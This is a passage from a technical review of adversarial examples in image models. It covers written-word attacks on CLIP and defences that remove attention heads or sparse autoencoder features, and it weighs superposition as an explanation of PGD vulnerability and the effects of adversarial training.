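The change in similarity can be small. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". CLIP models typically multiply cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the 478-to-1 ratio between these scores corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of ln(478) / 100, or about 0.06.

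These examples explain how a word can count as evidence for an object, but they don't prove that the attack needs a neuron that responds to both the word and the object. Units that respond only to text could also push the classification towards "iPod". Removing the money neuron to block the attack would also remove evidence that helps CLIP recognize real piggy banks, while removing text-only units should leave object recognition largely intact.

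The attack often works but also often fails. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five CLIP models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word on a Post-it note. The models chose the written word for 31–46% of the images and the correct object for 50–61%. As with pasted objects, some of these errors are debatable, because none of the captions describes an object with a note on it.

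### Deleting text units from an ordinary classifier

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) showed that a classifier without a text encoder can also be vulnerable to typographic attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered these attacks a peculiarity of CLIP that comes from training on images and text together. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They then tested it on 1,000 images with random class names, most of them wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

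To find the units responsible, they used MILAN, the method that describes units in words. Of the 1,024 units they examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these text units alone and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out, non-adversarial images. Then they removed the text units one after another, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced accuracy the least.

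Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the attacked images by 4.9 points, which is 44% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Ranking all units in the same way, regardless of their descriptions, led to a gain of less than one point, so the descriptions had identified units that mattered for the error. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because attacked images were used to decide when to stop deleting. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

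The order of deletion may also have hidden part of the effect. The held-out images came from the training set, where half the images carry a correct label, so reading helps to classify them. The units that contribute most to reading would therefore seem important and be deleted last. Hernandez and colleagues don't report, with this result, how well the edited network classified clean images or how much of its reading ability it lost.

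### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* describes a similar repair on CLIP itself, using a ViT-B/32. The researchers wrote misleading words on ImageNet-100 images and selected SAE features in the last layer whose average activation rose by at least 1. To catch related features, they added any whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. They then zeroed the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the 49,152. Because the images carried many different words, this selection favours features for writing in general over features for one particular word.

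The table compares the repair with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name. The figures are accuracy in classifying the pictured object. Disentangling and PAINT are smaller datasets of Post-it attacks.

| Images | No defence | SAE features removed | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000) | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
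| PAINT (110) | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Disentangling (180) | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

On PAINT, the SAE repair corrected only four or five more classifications than it broke, too few to support a firm conclusion. The gain on Disentangling was about 45 images, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points, so the model kept most of its object recognition, but the main experiments don't test how the repair affected its ability to read text.

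The researchers compared SAE features with neurons on a different task, in which CLIP had to tell men from women without relying on blonde hair. Removing SAE features for blonde hair raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons selected in the same way raised it to 78.9% at most. SAE features may separate a concept from the rest of the network more cleanly than neurons do, though the typographic experiment didn't include this comparison.

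### Removing the attention heads that carry text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) removed attention heads from CLIP. CLIP's vision transformers hold one token for each patch of the image, plus a class token whose final value becomes the image's position in the shared space. A word in the image can affect the answer only if information about it reaches the class token. Attention heads transfer that information. Each head gives the tokens weights that add up to 1 and passes on a weighted sum of their contents.

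Hufe and colleagues first trained linear probes to identify the object and the written word from the class token. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy on the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end.

They then looked for heads that concentrate on writing. On 10,000 photographs with added text at the bottom, they scored each head by

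attention from the class token to patches with text / attention from the class token to all patches

and went through the heads from the highest score down. They removed a head if doing so raised accuracy on attacked images, and otherwise skipped it. The search ended before clean accuracy had fallen by one point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. Removing a head meant setting its contribution to the class token to zero, while the patches could still exchange information through it.

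The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal. The attacked images are ImageNet-100 photographs with a wrong class name written at a random position. In the reading test, the models had to choose which word from a short list appeared in an image.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked images | Clean images | Reading words | Attacked images, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
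| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 | 80.8 |

The last column shows results for a simpler defence, which detects and blurs text in the image before CLIP processes it. It did better than removing heads on every model and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Anyone who only wants a defence might prefer it, although it has to run on every image.

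Blurring the word also shows how much accuracy could return by removing heads, since it takes away the word's influence entirely. In ViT-B, removing eight heads recovered 19.9 of the 21.6 points that blurring recovered, or 92%. The share was 82–88% in ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, and 67% in ViT-G. So a small set of heads carried most of the attack's effect, though in ViT-G about a third of it came through other parts of the model.

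The edited models became much worse at naming words but hardly worse at naming objects, as one would expect if the heads specialise in text. The three largest models still identified just over half of the words, so an attack could still exploit their remaining ability to read.

Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the heads take from the image patches, instead of removing the heads. They fixed the weight the class token gives to itself at a value α between 0 and 1 and rescaled its weights for the patches to add up to 1 − α. The higher α was, the weaker the attack, which is good evidence that the heads help cause the error. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would make the test stronger, because changing α affects everything a head takes from the patches, including any information about objects.

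Removing the heads chosen on printed text also helped against handwriting, raising accuracy by 9 to 31 points on the three sets of Post-it attacks. Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Written labels had reduced its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing text heads raised accuracy on the images with written labels to 81.4%, and accuracy on the clean images was 84.4%.

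### How few heads are enough

The score in *Dyslexify* measures where a head attends but ignores what information it takes from there. Liu and colleagues combined the two. They drew random directions u in a head's output and calculated for each patch

attribution = A · (V − F)

where A is the attention weight of the patch, V is how strongly its information points along u, and F is the weighted average of V over all tokens. A positive value means that more attention to the patch would strengthen the direction. The head's text score is the average positive attribution on patches with text, divided by the sum of that average and the average on the other patches. If text patches average 0.09 and the others 0.01, the score is 0.9.

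They computed the scores for heads in the last fifth of the network and suppressed the heads that stood out within their layer. On ViT-H/14, they varied the cut-off:

| Heads suppressed | Correct object, RTA-100 | Written word chosen, RTA-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | not given |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

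Four heads accounted for more than half of the improvement, and going from 15 to 24 heads did not improve accuracy further. Removing the 24 heads that Hufe and colleagues selected in their ViT-H raised accuracy on the same images to only 68.3%, so the choice of heads matters more than their number.

The same group trained sparse features for each head separately in a second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They could then identify text features without marking any text. The images that most activate an object feature resemble one another, while those that most activate a text feature may share nothing except similar writing. Most heads whose features had unusually dissimilar top images also had high text scores.

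However, training the features didn't clearly help the researchers find better heads. Averaged over five models, accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55.1% to 70.8% when they scored heads with trained features and to 71.7% when they used random directions. Korznikov and colleagues had similarly found little difference between trained SAE features and random baselines. The head seems to be the useful unit here, whichever directions one uses to examine it.

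Suppressing a head on every image also affects images without text. The second paper therefore suppresses a head only when the size of its contribution to the class token is well above its average on text-free images. In the version that selects heads by the similarity of their top images, this reduced the average loss of clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

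### Vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about images have an image encoder like CLIP's but pass its patch tokens to a language model. Hufe and colleagues warned that their defence might not stop written-word attacks on these models, because it protects only the class token.

In their first paper, Liu and colleagues tried a stronger intervention on seven such models, setting the entire output of the text heads to zero. On questions about objects in images with misleading text, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in three versions of Qwen3-VL, by 1.5 to 1.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3, and by 0.2 points or less in two versions of InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues call these gains substantial, but the same approach had raised CLIP's accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points.

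The patches that show a word still contain its letters, so the language model may be able to read the word without those heads. The search may also have picked the wrong heads, because many of these models have no class token and Liu and colleagues used the token for the top left patch instead.

### Why written words are easier to trace

An attack that follows gradients, such as PGD, is bound to change units that strongly affect the answer. Writing "iPod" on a piece of paper uses no gradients, so the attack's design doesn't explain why its effect passes through a few attention heads. We therefore learn more about the network from this result than from a similar result with PGD.

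Researchers can also check more easily what the responsible parts do, because they can make two copies of a photograph that differ only in a word, and they know which patches contain it. Hufe and colleagues examined the head with the highest text score in ViT-B and found that the class token took more from the patches through this head when an image contained writing. The head behaved the same way on some clean photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright tags. The label "text" therefore described the head on both ordinary and attacked images, unlike the label "bird head" for the unit that Dong and colleagues studied.

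CLIP can also lose most of its ability to read and still recognise objects. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the snow and mountain units supplied evidence for the correct answer, "ski resort", so removing them reduced its accuracy on that scene. By contrast, when CLIP is shown an apple with a note on it, the text heads mostly supply evidence for the wrong answer.

A fixed attack makes the cause easier to establish, but it may also make a defence look better than it is. Hufe and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, isn't feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. But an attacker could try thousands of words, fonts, sizes and positions on the edited model and keep whatever worked. The attacker could also search for text that gets past the switch in the second paper by Liu and colleagues by changing the answer without pushing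 any head over its threshold.

### Whether the repairs help against faint perturbations

None of the main experiments on these repairs used imperceptible perturbations, and the repairs probably offer little protection against them. Removing eight heads from ViT-B leaves 136 that PGD can use to push the image towards a wrong caption, including heads that carry information about objects. Ghorbani and Zou's edited network had the same weakness.

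Faint perturbations might still work partly through the text heads. An attack targeting "iPod" could activate them without drawing visible letters, since CLIP has learned to use their output as evidence for the caption. One could test this with the measurement behind the switch, by running PGD against an unedited CLIP model and checking whether the text heads contribute more to the class token than they do on clean photographs. If they do, suppressing them might undo some of the existing perturbations. Testing whether the edited model is any more robust would require running PGD again with the heads suppressed.

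## Effects spread over many units and overlapping features

Hufe and colleagues could trace written-word attacks to a few attention heads because CLIP's class token receives most of its information about a word through those heads. A faint perturbation changes every pixel a little and can act through every unit in the network. Its effect may then have no single location in the network, even though each unit's share can be measured.

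### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the basic argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, the best strategy is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. The score then rises by

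ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε · n · (average size of a weight)

where n is the number of pixel values. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but the sum grows with n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights all have a size of 0.001, a budget of 8/255 is enough to raise the score by 4.7. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.012. This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation.

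Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over such short distances for the same reasoning to apply. This reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes each input value by ε in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

The same arithmetic applies inside the network. In the earlier example, 512 last-layer units each had a Δ-value of 100, with a margin of 2 and a weight difference of 0.02 per unit. Moving every unit by only 0.2 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 512 × 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 2.05, which is enough to change the answer.

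Activation patching can mislead researchers about such an attack. Each unit contributes 0.004 to the shift, so restoring one unit recovers only 0.2% of it. However, the attack overshot the decision boundary by only 0.048, so restoring any 13 units brings back the right answer. A researcher who restored 13 units with convincing labels might conclude that those units had caused the error, although any other 13 would have worked too. If the attack had moved every unit by 0.4 instead, it would take 263 restored units to correct the answer. Restoring the same number of random units is therefore an important control, especially for attacks like Carlini-Wagner that barely cross the boundary.

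Real attacks spread their effects less evenly than this. The best single unit in Rathi and Yu's experiment recovered about a fifth of the logit gap, and Ghorbani and Zou could stop existing PGD perturbations from reaching their target class by removing 16 of 17,216 filters. The linear argument shows that an attack can work without any important unit, but not that real attacks do. It also doesn't explain why a classifier would give weight to changes that people can't see.

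### Predictive patterns without a label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in photographs that predict the class but that a small perturbation can remove or reverse. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +0.01 in photographs of cats and −0.01 in photographs of dogs. Training for accuracy favors using this texture because it helps predict the class. But a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, is enough to change the texture's strength in a dog photograph to the cat average without any visible change.

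Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which they perturbed images to make a network predict a wrong class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. A person would see a dog labelled "cat", yet the new network learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, include this result among six facts about adversarial examples that they think a theory should explain.

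If this account is right, some of the units that an attack changes have no correct label. Network dissection can only choose from concepts that people have marked in images, and nobody can mark a texture they don't see. A unit that responds to such a texture might get no label, or it might get a misleading one, because a texture that occurs mostly on birds will overlap with the mask for "bird". Dong and colleagues' unit 147, which responded to bird heads in clean photographs and to other objects in attacked ones, could be such a unit.

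A small example from Mikriukov and colleagues also suggests this. They searched a ResNet-18 layer for recurring activation patterns, first on photographs of fire trucks and then on the same photographs after attacks had made the network classify them as taxis. A windshield pattern appeared in both sets, although it highlighted somewhat different areas. On images from an attack closely related to PGD, they also found a pattern that they couldn't interpret and that had no close counterpart in the clean images. This finding doesn't prove that the second pattern predicts taxis in ordinary photographs. One could test that by measuring how well the pattern separates clean images of taxis from those of fire trucks.

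### A few directions across many neurons

An effect can involve every neuron and still be simple. In the example with 512 units, the attack changes every unit, and together these changes move the layer's activations along a single direction, the one that gives each unit equal weight. Researchers who measured each neuron separately would find 512 tiny effects, but they would find one large effect if they happened to examine that direction.

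The change in one attacked image is always a single direction, so it only becomes informative if the same directions recur across images. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds a set of directions at right angles to one another and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. They applied it to the differences between attacked and clean activations in a late layer. Converting their percentages into numbers of directions gives the following:

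| Network (channels in the layer) | PGD: half the variance | PGD: 90% | Carlini-Wagner: half the variance | Carlini-Wagner: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 44 | 273 | 33 | 243 |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 46 | 273 | 48 | 276 |
| MobileNet (960) | 36 | 343 | 22 | 254 |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 59 | 298 | 53 | 270 |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 55 | 485 | 27 | 248 |

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the perturbation. A few directions do account for half of its variance, but accounting for 90% takes hundreds, which in the ResNet-18 is more than half of those available. They also give no baseline, and differences between two clean photographs, or between a photograph and a noisy copy, may be just as concentrated. Variance also doesn't measure effect on the model's answer, since a direction with little variance can still change the answer if the later layers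 are sensitive to it.

A second experiment measured that effect. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted three directions from the changes, using a method that allows only non-negative weights. They then took the clean activations h and added growing amounts of the attack's change along one direction m at a time:

h + γ · (part of the change that lies along m)

With one or two of the three directions, the model's confidence in the target class rose and its confidence in the original class fell, though more slowly than with the full change. The third direction often raised confidence in the original class. In activation-patching terms, this tests sufficiency, and it is the best evidence here that a few directions can produce much of an attack's effect. To test necessity, one would remove the same directions from the attacked activations and check whether the model gave the right answer again.

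The method replaces every decrease in activation with zero before looking for directions, so it can find what an attack adds to a layer but not what the attack suppresses.

The directions also recurred across starting classes. Attacks on a ResNet-50 that aimed at "taxi" gave 63 directions (three from each combination of seven starting classes and three attacks). Two groups of about 20 pointed in similar directions, and each included vehicles, animals and fruit as starting classes. Some of this similarity is inevitable. The directions have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones tend to have a cosine similarity above zero, and every attack on "taxi" has to raise the same logit. The result still explains how single-unit studies can find so little consistency. Rathi and Yu found 87 different best units when they changed the photograph and kept the same target, which could happen even if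 the attacks had moved the activations in similar directions each time.

### How overlapping features interfere

Superposition offers a reason why so many units and features would be involved. If a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one feature also changes what the network reads for others. Stevinson and colleagues write the linear readout of feature j as

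readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features i, a is how active a feature is, and v is its direction, with unit length. The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. On ordinary images most features are inactive, so most terms in the sum are zero. An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary images rarely contain.

For example, five features can lie in two dimensions, spaced 72 degrees apart. An attacker can change each feature by at most ε and wants to raise the readout of feature 1.

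| Feature | Angle to feature 1 | Overlap (cosine) | Change | Effect on the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | +ε | 1.00ε |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | +ε each | 0.31ε each |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | −ε each | 0.81ε each |

The total is 3.24ε. If the five features were at right angles in five dimensions, the attacker could shift the readout by only ε. Ten features at equal angles in the same two dimensions would allow a shift of 6.47ε.

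These figures assume that the attacker can change each feature independently and in either direction. If the features start at zero and can't go negative, the attacker can't use features 3 and 4, and the total falls to 1.62ε. The figures also assume a separate budget for each feature. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of all five changes together, the largest shift would be 1.58ε. The readout is assumed to be linear, with no threshold, but in a real network a negative bias and a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference. The budget here also limits changes to features, while a real attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, and a given change in the pixels may move some features much further than others.

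The calculation resembles the linear argument, since both add up many small effects. But the linear argument holds for any weights, while this one predicts, more specifically, that an attack can change features whose only relation to the target is that their directions overlap with the target's. Gorton and Lewis use this to explain why perturbations look like noise. They also argue that the effects compound, because the features an attack corrupts in one layer can interfere with more features in the next.

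### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested the connection between superposition and adversarial examples in small artificial networks. The networks compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then try to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When each feature is zero on a larger share of the inputs (higher sparsity), training packs more features into the same hidden units, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed, with perturbations limited to one tenth of the average input's size.

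Gorton and Lewis extended this work and gave four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main cause. The first is a theoretical argument that superposition could account for the known facts about adversarial examples. Two others come from toy models, and the fourth comes from ResNet-18.

The first toy experiment trained 30 models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying the share of inputs on which a feature is active from 100% down to 10%. In a toy model, superposition can be measured directly as features per dimension, the sum of all squared weights in W divided by 20. With the attack used by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with features per dimension, except for a sharp dip where the features formed opposite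 pairs. The dip likely occurs because raising a feature can only lower the readout of its opposite, and the ReLU turns negative readouts into zero.

For the second, Gorton and Lewis trained the same kinds of models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models became less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

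The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sparsity drives both quantities in those models and also changes the inputs that the attack starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make sparse models look more robust, not less. The adversarially trained models only partly support the hypothesis, because they were often more robust than ordinary models with the same amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

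Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions but have different adversarial examples. In both, the directions for classes 1 and 2 are at right angles, and an attack moves an input from class 1 to class 2. In the first network, the direction for class 3 lies halfway between the other two. It overlaps equally with both, so the attack doesn't change the input's component along it. In the second, the direction for class 3 lies halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, and the attack changes that component strongly.

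Their own toy task has the advantage that the right answer is always known, even after an attack. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network must compress the input into m dimensions and then pick one of k classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

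They derived the perturbation that most increases one class's lead over another and found that PGD nearly reproduced it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited evidence that overlapping features cause the vulnerability. In a linear network, the formula is just the gradient of the margin between the classes, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not the features overlap. The survey similarly cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

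The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more persuasive. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This also counts against an explanation from linearity alone, because the network was still linear. Small changes still added up, but they changed the answer only when they changed the correct class too. In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues measured accuracy under attack while increasing the number of classes per dimension:

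| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without any overlap, because there are more competing classes and the margins between them are narrower. But this doesn't appear to be the main cause of the results in the table. The network with ten classes in five dimensions was far more robust (87.2%) than the one with eight classes in two dimensions (11.1%), although it also had more dimensions.

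Superposition may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and varied how the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations between neighbouring classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

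They also proved that rotating a network's features, together with the directions that read them, does not change the best attack. Bau and colleagues had found that rotating a layer removes most of its labelled units, although the network can still compute exactly the same output. Rotation changes neither the overlaps between features nor the adversarial examples, so the overlaps are a better candidate for explaining vulnerability than the labels of single units.

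### Evidence from trained image classifiers

Researchers don't know the true features of a real network, so they can't measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a substitute. If a layer holds more overlapping features, an SAE limited to a fixed number of active features should reconstruct the layer's activations less accurately. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. With 8, 16 or 32 active SAE features, the more robust networks consistently had lower errors.

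Gorton and Lewis had no other hypothesis for what could lower the error. But adversarial training might concentrate a layer's activations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped as much as before. There is also some doubt about which network they used, because the layers they describe have 256 to 2,048 channels, the widths of a ResNet-50, whereas the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512.

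They also counted the active SAE features in each layer. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. The PGD increase is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once, and with SAEgis needing at least 128 features to detect attacks reliably. But an SAE trained on ordinary images may need extra features to reconstruct any unusual activation. Repeating the count after moving the activations equally far in a random direction would show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

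This is the only one of the four lines of evidence from a real network, and it tests how robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test the effect on robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer by inserting a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers. This layer forces the class directions to overlap more, and the attacks' side effects on other classes then followed those overlaps more closely. The vision transformer with the narrowest layer had such low clean accuracy that the result was hard to apply to ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-50 largely avoided this problem. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 94.5% with a two-dimensional layer and 97.2% with a ten-dimensional one. The correlation between the overlaps and the side effects was 0.80 with two dimensions and 0.33 with ten.

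Part of that fall may come from the number of dimensions alone. An attack in two dimensions has few ways to move towards the target, so its side effects are easy to predict. They are harder to predict in ten dimensions, because the attack can also move sideways.

They found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. As they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. However, the correlation measures how well the overlaps predict an attack's side effects, not how often attacks succeed.

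On success itself, their results for the vision transformer are less favourable to the superposition account. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, where "corrupted" means ordinary damage such as blur and noise, and the PGD budget was 2/255:

| Dimensions before the output | Clean | Corrupted | Under PGD | Correct images that survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
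| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD barely changes, and conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But reducing the overlap didn't make the network noticeably more robust, although the same intervention eliminated adversarial examples in the toy task. The network with the most overlap kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers (last column).

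Overlap in earlier layers could explain the difference, since widening the last layer does not reduce that overlap. The attack may also have been strong enough to hide any improvement. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They also claim that an attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. Based on these figures, the overlap between class directions was probably not the transformer's main weakness.

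Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested a prediction of the superposition account, that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. They measured each SAE feature's share p of the total activation over many images and calculated

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

F is the effective number of features, and the measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6, because three of them contribute little. In a layer of two neurons, the measure would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. On toy models, where the answer could be checked, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

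Bereska and colleagues then applied PGD training to networks of various sizes. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, networks that distinguished two classes ended up with as many as twice their original number of features, while those that distinguished ten lost up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, and those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, but the deep layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. That growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. They conclude that the training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

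This could reconcile their ResNet-18 result with Gorton and Lewis's. A ResNet-18 has plenty of spare capacity when it distinguishes ten classes, but not when it distinguishes ImageNet's 1,000. The two groups also used different measures, so comparing their results requires an experiment that applies both measures to the same networks.

Bereska and colleagues show that more robust networks don't always have fewer features. Their claim that the findings contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability is too strong, for two reasons. First, having more features means more overlap only if there are too few dimensions for them. A layer of 512 neurons can go from 100 effective features to 200 and still keep them all at right angles. The results are given as ratios to the count before adversarial training, so they don't show whether a layer crossed that limit. Second, adversarial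 training may make a network robust in some other way, even if superposition was one cause of its weakness.

The measure, F, also depends on how evenly the features share the activation, so it would rise if adversarial training only spread the same activation more evenly over existing features without adding any. Some of the results are still unexplained, such as those from three-class tasks in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

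### Fragile patterns and fragile representations

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to fragile patterns in the data, which a small change in the pixels can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents patterns, so the same pattern could be robust if its direction were at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it interfered with them.

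The experiment with wrong labels doesn't settle whether adversarial perturbations work by interference. In the five-feature example, the perturbation is designed to exploit overlaps, but ε of the total shift of 3.24ε still comes from feature 1 itself. Such a perturbation therefore contains some real evidence for the target class, and a second network could learn from it. Similar networks may also have similar overlaps, as the transfer experiments suggest.

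In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a reply to Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi (2026) combines the two accounts. Elimadi argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2), with the weak ones standing for non-robust features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

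The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it very likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's size, which comes mostly from the strong features. At the sparsity levels in the experiment, the budget was about 1, while a weak feature cannot exceed 0.2. The attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping one is of little use to the model. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently led to more dropped features there. At a sparsity of 0.98 and above, both kinds of model kept all their features.

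Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the retained ones did. This is hard to interpret because a feature counts as dropped when its weights are almost zero, and such weights can point in an almost arbitrary direction after rescaling to unit length.

The experiment shows that a network can lose superposition as a side effect of dropping fragile features. Less superposition in a robust network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that superposition made the original network vulnerable. A further experiment could separate the two causes by varying a feature's strength independently of its overlap with other features, and by using a perturbation budget small enough that the model still benefits from keeping the weak features.

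## What adversarial training does to individual units

If attacks succeed by changing a network's units, training the network to resist them should change how its units behave. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models, and Elimadi traced this to the loss of fragile features. But toy models have no units that detect things like birds or snow, so they can't show whether adversarial training makes a unit's label more reliable or changes what the unit detects.

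### Training units to ignore the perturbation

After finding that a bird-head unit responded to attacked images without birds, Dong and colleagues tried to correct such units by training. Ordinary adversarial training only rewards the right class, so the units could still follow the perturbation as long as the output came out right. Dong and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the units themselves and minimised

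α · Loss(x, y) + (1 − α) · Loss(x\*, y) + β · ‖φ(x) − φ(x\*)‖₂²

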